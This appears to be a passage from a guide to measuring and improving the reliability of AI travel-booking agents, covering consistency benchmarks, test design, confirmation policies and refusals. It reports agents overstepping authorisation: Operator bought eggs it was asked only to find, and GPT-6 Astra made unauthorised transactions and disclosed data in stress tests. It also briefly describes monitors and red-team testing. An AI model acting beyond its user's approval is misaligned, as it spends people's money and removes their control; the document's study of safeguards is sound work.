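One could object that reliability doesn't need its own measures because a sufficiently capable agent will also be reliable. An agent that completes every task correctly is consistent by definition, and it can accurately report 100% confidence every time. On this view, developers should simply make agents more accurate.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy. Current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve. Below perfect accuracy, two agents with the same average can fail in very different ways. One might fail on a fixed set of requests that a developer can find and block, and the other on a different set each time.

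The reply is right for today's agents, and the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 is a good example. But the objection has some merit as accuracy approaches 100%, because agents with the same average can differ less and less in pass^5. If an agent succeeds on 99% of attempts across its test requests, its pass^5 can't be below about 95%. For a booking agent at that level, the severity of the remaining failures would matter more than their pattern.

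### Why an agent succeeds once and then fails

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, looked for the causes of inconsistency on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. An agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks (pass@10) and in all ten attempts on about 36% (pass^10). On roughly four tasks in ten, then, it succeeded in some attempts but not all.

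One obvious possible cause of inconsistent results is the randomness in how models choose their output. The researchers removed it from three small models. In a further condition, they also made each model write a plan once and reuse it in every run. The table gives the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded.

| Model | Normal | No randomness | No randomness, fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
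| Qwen | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |

Removing randomness helped OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5 but harmed Qwen. Adding a fixed plan undid most of the harm to Qwen, barely helped OpenCUA and erased most of UI-TARS-1.5's gain. A fixed plan can also be bad, in which case the agent will follow it every time. None of the models became consistent, partly because the computer doesn't behave the same way each time. In a separate test, cosmetic changes to the screen lowered the share for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61.2% to 55.7%.

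Clearer instructions helped more. The researchers rewrote the tasks to state what counted as success, and tested three larger models. They also let the agents retry failed tasks up to five times, either with no specific feedback or with a simulated user who explained what was wrong.

| Model | Original instructions | Clearer instructions | Retries without specific feedback | Retries with an explanation |
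|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt with clear instructions worked slightly better than repeated attempts at the original task. Kimi gained little from clearer instructions alone but a great deal from an explanation after a failure. These figures probably overstate what a travel company could achieve, because Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wrote the clearer instructions with the help of the code that graded the tasks, which no traveller can supply. An explanation also comes too late if the agent has already bought a non-refundable ticket. The experiments on randomness used weaker models than the experiments on instructions, so we can't strictly rank the causes from the two tables.

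Still, the results suggest that missing constraints also make an agent less consistent. If the Lisbon request doesn't mention refundability, the agent may buy a refundable fare in one run and a non-refundable one in the next.

The researchers also tried plans based on what had worked and what had gone wrong in earlier runs. Starting from the clearer instructions, two rounds of this raised GPT-5's score from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi's from 38.2% to 42.4%, while Claude's fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. A plan that has already worked seems to be a better guide than one written in advance, though not for every model.

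### The models of late 2026

GPT-5 is now several generations old, and the newest models in Rabanser and colleagues' study date from May. The most relevant recent figures come from *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 models on 100 everyday tasks between 7 November and 2 December. Each task came with realistic files, some out of date or contradictory, and the agent had to meet every requirement to pass. The researchers ran almost every model in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task in each setting.

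GPT-6 Astra had the highest average success rate, 62.5%. It succeeded at least once in three attempts on 75.1% of tasks and all three times on 48.8%, so it failed every time on about a quarter of the tasks and had mixed results on another quarter. If its chance of success had been 62.5% on every task, it would have succeeded all three times on only 24% of them. GPT-6 Astra is therefore somewhere between agents A and B. Across all the models and harnesses, the average success rate was 42.9%, and all three attempts succeeded 26.5% of the time.

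These results are a better guide to current agents than GPT-5's 36%, but the two can't be compared directly because the tasks and the number of attempts differ. GPT-5 averaged 57.6% on OSWorld but completed only 45.4% of tasks on all three attempts. On the newer tasks, GPT-6 Astra fell from 62.5% to 48.8% by the same measure. Because the tasks differ, the similar drops leave open whether agents have improved, but they show that developers can't yet take repeatability for granted, even with a leading model.

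The way Koc and colleagues graded the tasks explains some of the failures. In one task, the agent had to recommend a restaurant and name the files behind its choice. Agents picked the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but met every requirement in only 220, and 518 attempts failed solely because the agent hadn't named the required files. A user might have been satisfied with most of those 518 answers. The language model used as a judge also graded about 10% of individual requirements differently from human reviewers, and inconsistent grading can make an agent look less consistent than it is.

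An attempt could reach a correct result but include an unsafe step, which a developer would miss by checking only whether the agent had finished the job. Of the attempts that met every requirement for correctness, 11.2% broke a safety requirement, such as the requirement to keep private information out of a reply. That percentage may be too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 10 of the 17 safety failures they checked. Koc and colleagues also didn't score how serious the violations were.

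Models can rank quite differently on travel tasks than they do overall. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 had the best overall average but succeeded in only 50% of attempts at travel and hospitality tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 56% of them, and the older GPT-5.4 in 68%. The tests used medium reasoning effort and limited the length of each response, which may have held some models back. Even so, a company that wants a model to make bookings should test candidates on that task before choosing one.

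*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on whether models still succeed when a question is reworded. It has 136 groups of questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. Each group contains four versions of a question, which differ in names, word order or layout. GPT-6.2 Astra was correct on 97.8% of single attempts and got all 16 attempts at a group (four per version) right 92.4% of the time. For Claude Fable 5.2, the figures were 93.4% and 73.7%.

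On this test, consistency has improved quickly along with accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1, the previous version of Fable, was correct on 85.7% of single attempts but got all 16 attempts right only 49.7% of the time. The improvement since then is faster than Rabanser and colleagues saw in earlier models, which gives the redundancy objection some support. But the questions need no tools and take one step, so they don't test how well an agent would handle a reworded booking request. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which is a more direct concern for an agent that reads calendars from screenshots.

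### A test for the Lisbon agent

A developer can combine these methods in their own test. The agent should book from a simulated airline and hotel, so that mistakes have no real consequences, and each run should start from the same state. After each run, code should repeat the agent's final check that the reservations match the request, and look for anything extra, such as a second hotel booking.

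Thirty varied requests with ten runs each would be a reasonable start. Some should involve two travellers, a flight that lands the next day or an impossible budget. Ten runs per request are enough for a rough estimate of pass^5, but a single failure in those ten lowers the request's estimate to 50%. The developer should therefore average the estimates over all thirty requests and not rely on any single one.

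The developer should then write about five rewordings of each request, including careless ones with typos, and have a person confirm that they keep every fact. The robustness score is the success rate on the rewordings divided by the success rate on the original requests. If the agent succeeds on 90% of the originals and 72% of the rewordings, the score is 0.8, which means that rewording the requests lowered its success rate by a fifth.

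The next step is to add faults to the test. Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail at random, which tests general resilience well, but a test for a travel-booking agent also needs a few deliberate traps. The most important is a payment that goes through although the airline's confirmation page never loads. An agent that simply tries again will buy a second ticket. Another trap is a hotel site that writes 9 March as 09/03, which an American reader would take for 3 September. The test should also include a reservation that stays "pending", to see whether the agent reports it as booked.

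For each run, the developer should record severity separately from success, because neither can stand in for the other.

| What happened | Request completed? | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stops before paying and reports that it couldn't find a suitable flight | No | None |
| Agent books the right trip but gives the hotel a passport number it didn't ask for | Yes | Medium |
| Agent books four hotel nights instead of three, with free cancellation | No | Low |
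| Agent buys a non-refundable flight in February | No | High |

Combining these measures into one number, as the safety formula does, can hide how serious the mistakes were. Rabanser and colleagues weight low, medium and high severity as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. With those weights, four refundable hotel mistakes in 100 runs produce the same safety score, 0.99, as one non-refundable flight in the wrong month, though most travellers would much rather have the hotel mistakes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends keeping such measures separate and reporting both how often the agent attempted a forbidden action and how often the system blocked it. If the harness stopped ten wrong payments, the user lost nothing, but the developer should still know that the agent tried to make them.

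The same document recommends setting minimum results before the runs begin. For the Lisbon agent, these could be a pass^5 of 80%, a robustness score of 0.95 and no high-severity errors. A developer who sets the minimums afterwards will be tempted to choose ones the agent has already met.

### How many runs are enough

An agent can pass every run of a test and still have a failure rate above zero. If it fails 1% of the time, the chance that it completes 300 independent runs without a failure is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So after 300 clean runs, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n clean runs, the upper limit is about 3/n, so 30 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 10%. OpenAI found 13 errors when it tested Operator's model on 100 prompts, but even zero errors would have been consistent with a failure rate of 3%.

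The Lisbon agent is unlikely to complete 300 varied bookings without a failure, given how the best models perform on everyday tasks. But the developer can apply the rule to any kind of failure. If an agent gave up on 40 of the 300 requests but made no wrong payments, the rule would put the rate of wrong payments at no more than about 1%. A company that makes 10,000 bookings a year might still face up to 100 wrong payments, so it may want a stricter limit. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 runs without a wrong payment.

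If one of the 300 runs contains a wrong payment, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and the developer would need about 475 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1%. Discarding the batch and starting again with the same agent isn't legitimate, because an agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about an even chance of producing at least one clean batch in 14 attempts. After a real change to the agent, a new batch is fair, but it should use new requests, since the developer may have fixed the agent only for the requests that failed.

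The runs also need to cover different requests. Three hundred successful runs of the Lisbon request show that the agent can book that trip, but they give very little evidence that it can book a family's trip to Osaka. Milletarì and Kundu use simulated results for 20 tasks, each run 20 times, to demonstrate the problem. The average success rate was 48%. Treating all 400 runs as separate evidence gave a standard error (the typical size of the error in the average) of 2.5 percentage points. The correct figure was 7.3 points, because the test had sampled only 20 tasks.

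In their formula, the variance of the average (the square of its standard error) is (V + W/N) / M, where M is the number of tasks, N is the number of runs per task, V measures how much the true success rate varies between tasks, and W measures the random variation between runs of the same task. Adding tasks therefore reduces the whole variance, but adding runs per task reduces only the W/N part. Repeated runs are the right way to measure consistency, but a final test of the failure rate should use 300 different requests once each. Those requests must also resemble the ones that real users will send.

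Such a test is inexpensive. Koc and colleagues estimated that an attempt at one of their tasks cost $1.10 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.56 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so 300 attempts would cost about $330 or $170, excluding grading. A real booking may take more steps, but the whole test could still cost less than the Lisbon flight.

The developer will have to repeat the test whenever the model, the harness or the settings change. GPT-6 Astra's success rate ranged from 55.4% to 65.3% depending on the harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra's rose from 50.5% at its lowest reasoning effort to 66.4% at its highest. A company that moves its booking agent to a cheaper setting after the test is in effect using an untested agent.

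## Deciding which actions need the user's approval

An agent that gets one booking in twenty wrong can still be useful if the user sees each serious mistake before it takes effect. But a user who has to approve all 30 steps of the Lisbon booking might as well make it themselves. The developer therefore has to pick the few actions that need the user's approval.

### Four questions and four treatments

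For each action the agent might take, the developer should ask how bad an error would be, how easily someone could undo it, whom it would affect, and whether the user has already authorised the action. When OpenAI wrote its policy for Operator, it sorted tasks and actions by their potential for harm and by how easily a bad outcome could be reversed. Who is affected matters because users can accept a risk to their own money, but not on behalf of a colleague whose phone number the agent is about to give to a hotel.

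The answers determine which of four things the agent should do. It should act without asking if the action falls within the request and an error would do little harm or be easy to undo. It should show a confirmation and wait for a yes if an error would do serious harm or be hard to undo, if the action affects someone else, or if the user hasn't clearly authorised it. It should hand the step over to the user if the step needs a password or another secret, or if the user should take personal responsibility for it. It should refuse if the action would be wrong even with the user's approval, or if a mistake would do so much harm that a confirmation isn't enough protection.

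Authorisation is the hardest of the four to judge. "Book my trip for under $1,500" clearly allows the agent to search and shows that the user wants a ticket, but the user hasn't yet seen the flight. OpenAI tells developers that permission in the first message can be enough for some actions, such as logging in to a site the user asked to visit or uploading a file. For sensitive data, the permission has to be specific, such as "give the airline my passport number" rather than "do whatever you need to". Deleting data, sending messages and confirming payments always need new approval from the user.

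The table applies the four questions to the Lisbon trip.

| Action | Likely error | Who is affected | Can it be undone? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for flights and hotels | A wasted search | User | Nothing to undo | Act |
| Place a free hold on a fare | Wrong flight held | User | Lapses on its own | Act |
| Reserve a room with free cancellation | An extra night | User | Yes, until the deadline | Act, then tell the user |
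| Type the passport number into the airline's form | The wrong company receives it | User | No | Ask, unless the user approved this use |
| Buy the $780 ticket | Wrong month or name | User | Depends on the fare | Ask |
| Email the itinerary to a colleague | Wrong recipient | User and others | No | Ask |
| Enter an account password | A fake site receives it | User | Only partly | Hand over |
| Click past a browser warning about the hotel's site | A fake site receives the booking details | User | No | Hand over |
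| Transfer savings to cover the card bill | Money goes to the wrong account | User | Often not | Refuse |

Whether the agent should ask before reserving the hotel is debatable. OpenAI's guide would have it ask, because it must submit a form to a third party in the user's name. A fixed rule is easier to test than a judgement about costs, and it protects the user if the agent has misread the cancellation terms. The developer can satisfy both views by having the agent present the hotel and the flight together for approval. The guide allows one confirmation to cover several actions if they are well defined and about to happen.

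### How fares and cancellation terms change the answer

Whether the user can undo a purchase depends on rules set by the airline, the hotel or a government. If a traveller cancels a $780 flight, the airline might refund the whole amount in cash, give a credit for future flights or return nothing, depending on the fare. The credit is worth $780 only if the traveller will fly with that airline again before the credit expires. A fare with "no change fee" can still be expensive to change, because the traveller pays the difference if the new flight costs more.

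A hotel booking can become irreversible when its free-cancellation deadline passes. If the Lisbon hotel allows free cancellation until midnight on 7 March, cancelling a mistaken booking is free that afternoon but may cost $480 the next morning. The deadline is usually in the hotel's local time, so a user in Boston would normally have to cancel by 7 p.m. The agent should record the deadline with its time zone and remind the user before it passes.

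US law gives some travellers time to correct a mistaken booking. Under the Department of Transportation's 24-hour rule, if a customer books at least seven days before departure, the airline must either hold the reservation at the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment or let the customer cancel within 24 hours without a penalty. The rule covers American airlines and foreign airlines that fly from the United States, but not online travel agencies, although many offer something similar.

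For a departure on 9 March, a ticket bought from the airline on 1 March could be free to cancel for a day, while the same ticket bought on 3 March might not be. The airline chooses which of the two options to offer. If it offers the free hold, a traveller who pays immediately has no right under the rule to cancel for free. The agent should therefore rely on the terms shown at checkout and treat the ticket as irreversible if it can't find them.

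Free cancellation also doesn't undo every consequence. If the agent buys a February ticket by mistake, cancels it the same evening and finds that the March flight now costs $850, the user has lost $70. Someone also has to notice the mistake within the 24 hours.

*Computer Control by Agentic Systems with World Models of User Interfaces* (Hartmann and Carbune, 2025) proposes an agent that predicts both its next action and whether that action is reversible. It carries out reversible actions directly and reviews irreversible ones before going ahead. In training, it receives the largest penalty for actions that are both wrong and irreversible. Reviewing irreversible actions is a sensible use of extra computation and could catch some errors without bothering the user. But to judge whether a booking is reversible, the agent still has to open the fare conditions, because the payment button doesn't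 show the refund terms.

### When an interruption is worth its cost

The choice between acting and asking can be put as a formula. The agent should ask if

chance of error × unrecoverable loss × chance the user would notice > cost of interrupting.

The left side is the loss that a confirmation is expected to prevent. A confirmation prevents a loss only if the agent has made an error, the error would cause a loss that nobody can recover, and the user spots it. Suppose the agent makes an error in 5% of bookings, the user would notice 90% of those errors in the confirmation, and an interruption costs the user $1 worth of time and annoyance. These values are invented, but the results differ so much that moderate changes to the values wouldn't alter most of the conclusions.

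| Purchase | Unrecoverable loss | Value of asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable flight | $780 | $35.10 | Yes |
| Non-refundable hotel, three nights | $480 | $21.60 | Yes |
| Flight with 24-hour cancellation, if half of all errors come to light in time | $390 on average | $17.55 | Yes |
| Refundable hotel with $5 at stake | $5 | $0.23 | No |

With these values, asking is worthwhile whenever more than about $22 is at stake. The 24-hour rule halves the value of asking about the flight in this example, but asking remains worthwhile unless the user would discover about 97% or more of errors within a day.

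The developer can estimate the chance of error from the tests of whole bookings. For the $780 ticket, asking the user is worthwhile unless the error rate is below about 0.14%. By the 3/n rule, the developer would need about 2,100 test bookings without a wrong ticket to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low. Few developers will have that many, so confirming non-refundable flights with the user is the right default.

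The downside of interrupting the user is harder to estimate. It may be a delay of a few seconds if the user is at a desk, but a sleeping user won't answer until morning, and the fare may have risen by then. Developers can also make an agent ask too often. OpenAI warns them that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result, so it may stop when the user expects it to make a reasonable assumption and continue.

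A serious limit of the formula is that it counts the cost of mistakes but ignores whether the user has agreed to the purchase. Suppose waiting until morning would probably add $40 to the fare. Interrupting the user would then cost more than its $35 benefit, so an agent following the formula would buy a $780 ticket while the user sleeps. Most users would object even if it were the right ticket. The agent should place a hold if it can, or get approval in advance for any suitable flight below a stated price. That approval can be stored in a purchase mandate, a machine-checkable record of what the user agreed to buy.

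The harm from a leaked passport number or an email to the wrong colleague also has no obvious dollar figure. The formula is best for deciding whether to act or ask when only the user's own money is at risk and the user has already authorised that sort of purchase, while fixed rules are better for everything else.

### Whether agents ask when they should

Before OpenAI added confirmations, Operator made 13 errors in 100 test prompts, five of them hard to reverse. After training, it asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases where it should have, across 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%.

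That estimate assumes that users catch almost every mistake they are shown. If Operator asks for approval before 92% of risky actions and users catch 98% of the mistakes they are shown, the reduction is 0.92 × 0.98, or 90%. If users catch 90%, it falls to 83%, and if they catch half, to 46%. Laboratory tests can measure the model's recall, but the share of mistakes that users catch depends on how carefully they read in everyday use.

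In February 2025, about two weeks after Operator's release, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs for delivery. Operator bought some through Instacart without asking for confirmation, and the order came to $31.43 with fees and a tip. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguard had failed. We can't tell from a single case how often this happened, but an agent with 92% recall would be expected to miss about one confirmation in twelve.

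The developer also has to ask separately whether the user authorised the action, as Fowler's eggs show. With the invented values above, a confirmation for a $31.43 purchase is worth $1.41, barely more than the cost of the interruption. Operator's decision was therefore almost defensible on money alone. The main problem was that it bought the eggs when Fowler had only asked it to find them.

OpenAI repeated its confirmation tests on later systems. When it moved Operator to the newer o3 model, OpenAI (2025) reported that recall had risen to 94% and that the agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the test. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers the product that followed in July, which combined Operator's browser with research tools and a way to run code. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the figures for a model released in April 2026.

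| System | Confirmations in general | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | Not given separately | Not given separately |
| Operator with o3, May 2025 | 94% | 100% | Not given separately |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |

Scores for payments improved quickly and have stayed at or near 100%, while the general figure has hardly moved. Small differences in the general figure mean little. When OpenAI compared the three agents of 2025 side by side, both versions of Operator scored slightly lower than before, at 90.8% and 92.1%. OpenAI also considers ChatGPT agent's 91.0% an underestimate, because many of the failures counted against it were scoring mistakes. The 3/n rule also applies to the perfect scores, so if a test contained 60 payments, a score of 100% would rule out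 only failure rates above about 5%.

Recall also doesn't measure how many unnecessary questions an agent asks, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100% but be useless. Developers should therefore report the average number of confirmations per booking alongside recall.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more demanding test that counts harmful outcomes as well as failures to ask. OpenAI placed its models in realistic email, browsing, sales and project-management software. It made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each task could still be completed safely. OpenAI tested each model once without a confirmation policy and once with a policy that stated when the model must stop for approval.

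| Model | Unauthorised transactions, without → with policy | All unintended outcomes, without → with policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% → 5.3% | 19.7% → 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% → 4.6% | 13.5% → 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% → 7.4% | 18.8% → 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% → 4.3% | 3.4% → 3.0% |

The written policy cut unauthorised transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol by about four-fifths. It had less effect on GPT-6 Astra, which made slightly fewer of them without the policy than Sol did with it. So training now prevents many of the unauthorised transactions that instructions used to prevent. Astra disclosed data about as often with the policy (4.5%) as without it (4.3%). A developer who relies on the agent to ask before payments should add a separate check on what it types into forms.

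OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke failures, so the remaining 4.3% of unauthorised transactions isn't the rate in ordinary use. But it shows that a model can fail to ask for approval even when instructed to. The harness should therefore also block any payment for which it has no record of the user's approval.

OpenAI trains its models to follow a company-wide policy for high-risk actions and a subordinate confirmation policy that developers can adjust. A travel company could, for example, require approval for any non-refundable rate. Before releasing dots, OpenAI had testers try to trick the agents into harmful actions, including in scenarios where the user had told a dot never to ask permission. In early tests, dots showed weaknesses in how they asked for confirmation and handled sensitive information. OpenAI reports that changes to the policy reduced these weaknesses in the scenarios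 it tested.

### Recognising a risky click

If the agent books through an airline's API, the harness can recognise a payment by the name of the operation, but on a website the system has to work out what each click will do.

*WebGuard*, by Zheng, Liao and colleagues, presents a dataset for testing whether models can do this. Trained annotators explored 193 websites, including travel-booking sites, and labelled 4,939 actions as safe, low-risk or high-risk. Safe actions have only trivial effects, such as opening another page. Low-risk actions have minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a basket. High-risk actions are significant or irreversible, or may affect other people, such as sending an email or deleting an account. The developer of the Lisbon agent could let it take safe and low-risk actions on its own and require the user's approval for high-risk ones.

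The researchers then showed models a page and a proposed click and asked them to label the click's risk. GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all recognised fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions, and o3 recognised as few as 26% on rarely visited sites. Extra reasoning tended to improve a model's overall accuracy but often made it underestimate high risks. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did better on high-risk actions, recognising up to 80% on one set of sites, but it correctly labelled only 22% of the low-risk actions there. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what GPT-6.2 Astra could do.

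Zheng and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, on part of the dataset to serve as a dedicated guard. Its recall for high-risk actions rose from 20% to 76%, and its overall accuracy from 37% to 80%. Recall was 90% on unfamiliar websites of a kind included in the training data, but only 67% on social and entertainment sites, which the researchers had kept out of training. The training data included travel sites, so 90% is probably the better estimate for an unfamiliar hotel page.

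Still, the guard would miss one high-risk click in ten. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% recall unacceptable for payments and legal commitments. A guard this accurate is useful as an automated second check on an agent that already asks for approval on its own, but it shouldn't be the only protection. The agent and the guard may also make the same mistake, such as failing to recognise that a button labelled "Continue" makes a payment.

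The models also raised false alarms, flagging a "Checkout" button that only opened the next page and steps in the middle of a passport application when only the final submission had legal effect. Here *WebGuard* and OpenAI define risk differently. *WebGuard* generally treats filling in a form as harmless until someone submits it, whereas OpenAI counts typing sensitive data as sending it. OpenAI's rule is safer for the Lisbon trip because a web page can transmit what a visitor types before anyone presses a button. A developer who trains a guard on *WebGuard* should relabel the steps that involve passport and card numbers.

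### What a confirmation should show

A confirmation can catch an error only if it displays the wrong detail. "Shall I go ahead with the booking?" gives the user no chance of noticing a February flight, so by the formula the question has no value at all. For the Lisbon trip, a good confirmation might read:

Before booking a trip, an agent might ask the user, "Should I buy this flight for $780 and reserve this hotel for $480? The flight leaves Boston on 9 March and lands in Lisbon on 10 March, and the return flight is on 13 March. The fare includes one cabin bag and can't be refunded after purchase. The ticket will be in the name of Katherine Doe, as in the passport, and the airline will receive the passport number. The hotel is 1.2 km from the congress centre, and the reservation is for three nights, from 10 to 13 March. You can cancel it free of charge until midnight on 7 March, Lisbon time.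 The total is $1,260 of your $1,500 limit."

The month appears as a word because 03/09 could mean 3 September or March 9. The number of nights lets the user question an extra one. The refund terms appear next to each price because they determine how carefully the user needs to read. OpenAI also tells developers to state what data the agent will share, who will receive it and why.

The harness should take the details in a confirmation request, such as the travel date, from the checkout page or the supplier's reply, not from the model's summary. If the user asked for a March flight and the model selected another month without detecting the error, its summary will still list March, and the user will approve the wrong ticket. The harness can also compare the details with the stored constraints and highlight any difference, which is easier to notice than a wrong date among correct details.

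The approval should cover only what the user saw, so if the fare rises to $812 before the payment goes through, the harness should ask again. The request for approval also shouldn't combine the flight with vague steps, such as "and any extras I may need".

A user may not answer an agent's question. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that this agent asks for approval before checking out a basket, but that in some other cases it can carry on if the user doesn't respond to a request for feedback. Carrying on is reasonable if the question is which hotel photos to show. For a purchase, the agent should treat silence as a no and save its work until the user returns.

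### Handover and watch mode

A handover goes further than a confirmation because the user performs the step. OpenAI's guide requires a handover for the final step of changing a password and for bypassing a browser's safety warning. Operator and ChatGPT agent had a takeover mode, in which the user controlled the browser to enter login or payment details. This keeps those details from the model and makes the user look at the page that will receive them.

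When the agent takes back control, it should read the page again before acting. The user may have added a bag, picked a different fare or finished the purchase while entering the card number. An agent that continues from its old screenshot could buy a second ticket.

OpenAI's Operator had a "watch mode" that paused it on email and similar sites when the user looked away. The mode applies to whole websites rather than single actions. Once ChatGPT agent entered a sensitive setting, such as a logged-in bank account, it kept watch mode on for the rest of the task. OpenAI listed the mode as a defence against both the agent's own mistakes and prompt injection.

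Watch mode lets the user catch a wrong step that no rule covers. But it checks only that the user is present, and a user can be present without paying attention. Watching also takes up all the time the agent was supposed to save. For the Lisbon trip, watch mode might be justified while the agent searches the user's inbox for a passport scan, but not while it compares thirty hotels.

### When people stop reading

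People pay less attention to prompts they see often, especially if the answer is nearly always yes. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions when installing it. In the hospital studies reviewed in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of software warnings about risky prescriptions. Users of agents may be following the same pattern. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its permission requests.

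Not all of these numbers are evidence of carelessness. A doctor may override a warning for a good reason, and attentive users would approve 93% of requests if 93% of them were fine. The Android result is the most direct evidence because it concerns attention and not just the final click, but an app permission is more abstract than a $780 charge. People probably read a payment request more carefully than a permission request, though they may not do so for the tenth one in an hour.

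Even a low rate of false alarms can nearly double the number of prompts in a booking. Suppose three of the 30 steps need approval and the guard wrongly flags 10% of the other 27. The user then sees almost six prompts on average, and nearly half of them are unnecessary. If the extra prompts lower the user's chance of noticing an error from 90% to 50%, the value of confirming the flight falls from $35.10 to $19.50. Each unnecessary prompt therefore costs more than the dollar of annoyance, because it also makes the user less likely to catch errors in the steps that do need approval.

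*Futurism*'s *Double Agent* accepts that approvals are good for safety but argues that they leave the technology "both too dumb and too powerful to just let loose". This fairly describes an agent that stops at every form. It is less persuasive for the Lisbon trip, where the agent can search and compare options for half an hour and then ask for one minute of the user's attention.

An agent can make reflexive approval less likely by asking less often and making the important questions look different. It can group the flight and hotel into one confirmation and report reversible steps after taking them. For a non-refundable purchase, the software running the agent could require the user to select the travel month before the "buy" button becomes active. Requiring this at every step would irritate users.

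The developer can also test whether users read confirmations by running a trial with simulated bookings, in which some confirmations contain a planted error, such as a date in the wrong month or a misspelt name. The share of these confirmations that participants reject estimates the chance that a user would notice an error, which is the least certain number in the formula. The planted errors should appear both early and late in a session, since attention is likely to decline.

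### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both companies publish general principles for their models' behavior, which matter when no specific confirmation rule fits. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should consider side effects, especially ones that are hard to reverse, when deciding whether and how to pursue a goal. They should also work within a scope agreed with the user, which includes the side effects the user will accept and when the model should pause for approval.

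Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. It lists the severity and reversibility of a harm among the things Claude should weigh, and it holds actions that nobody requested to a higher standard than actions a user asked for. It also notes that waiting for a person can take a lot of time during long tasks, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as by asking a question while it continues or by making its choices clear and reversible. However, Claude should take special care before a potentially destructive action, because that is usually when a pause is most worth the delay.

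The two documents would lead to the same choices on most of the Lisbon trip. Both favour the refundable room over a slightly cheaper non-refundable one if the user hasn't expressed a preference, and both weigh against adding a $50 airport transfer unasked. They differ more in how the agent should reason about a gap in its instructions. It would ask whether the transfer falls within the agreed scope under the Model Spec, and whether the user would object if asked under the constitution. The scope test is easier for a developer to code, because the harness can store a scope as a list of permitted purchases. Considering whether the user would object works better in situations that nobody listed, but only if the model guesses the user's wishes correctly.

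Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes. OpenAI trains its models on examples of how the Model Spec applies, but GPT-6 Astra still made unauthorised transactions in its hardest tests. The model that OpenAI held back in September didn't stay within the scope of its tasks, according to *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026). The harness should therefore check that the user has approved the $780 ticket before the agent can buy it, whatever principles the model has learned.

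## Refusing a task when it is requested

Suppose a user asks the Lisbon agent to pay for the trip with a stranger's card number. Asking the user to confirm the purchase would not protect the stranger, because the user would approve it. The agent should refuse before it takes the first step. The same applies to requests to buy illicit goods, harass someone or commit fraud, because the task itself is harmful.

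An agent may also refuse a lawful task, such as moving savings to pay a card bill, because a mistake would do too much harm. OpenAI calls this a proactive refusal, and Operator's refusals covered bank transactions, share trading and other high-stakes decisions.

Refusing harmful tasks becomes more important as agents improve, because an agent that books travel more reliably can also commit fraud more reliably. Proactive refusals, which exist only because the agent might make a mistake, lose their purpose as mistakes become rare. Developers should therefore record the reason for each refusal rule so that they can tell later which rules to relax.

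### How developers build refusals

Models learn most refusals in training. The developer shows the model many requests, some harmful and some that only look harmful, and rewards it for refusing the harmful ones and completing the rest. When OpenAI moved Operator to the o3 model, it reused its existing training data on harmful agent tasks and added examples of when to refuse and when to ask for confirmation. A trained model can respond to requests that nobody anticipated, but it can also refuse harmless ones or complete harmful ones.

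The harness can block every address on a list, regardless of the model's judgement or how persuasive the user is. OpenAI blocked Operator from sites that could enable activities its policies prohibit. But a site block prevents reading as well as buying, and it doesn't cover sites too new to be on the list.

Developers can also run separate programs that monitor the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that sort content into categories such as safe or unsafe and can stop an answer while the model is still producing it. Other systems detect suspicious patterns across conversations.

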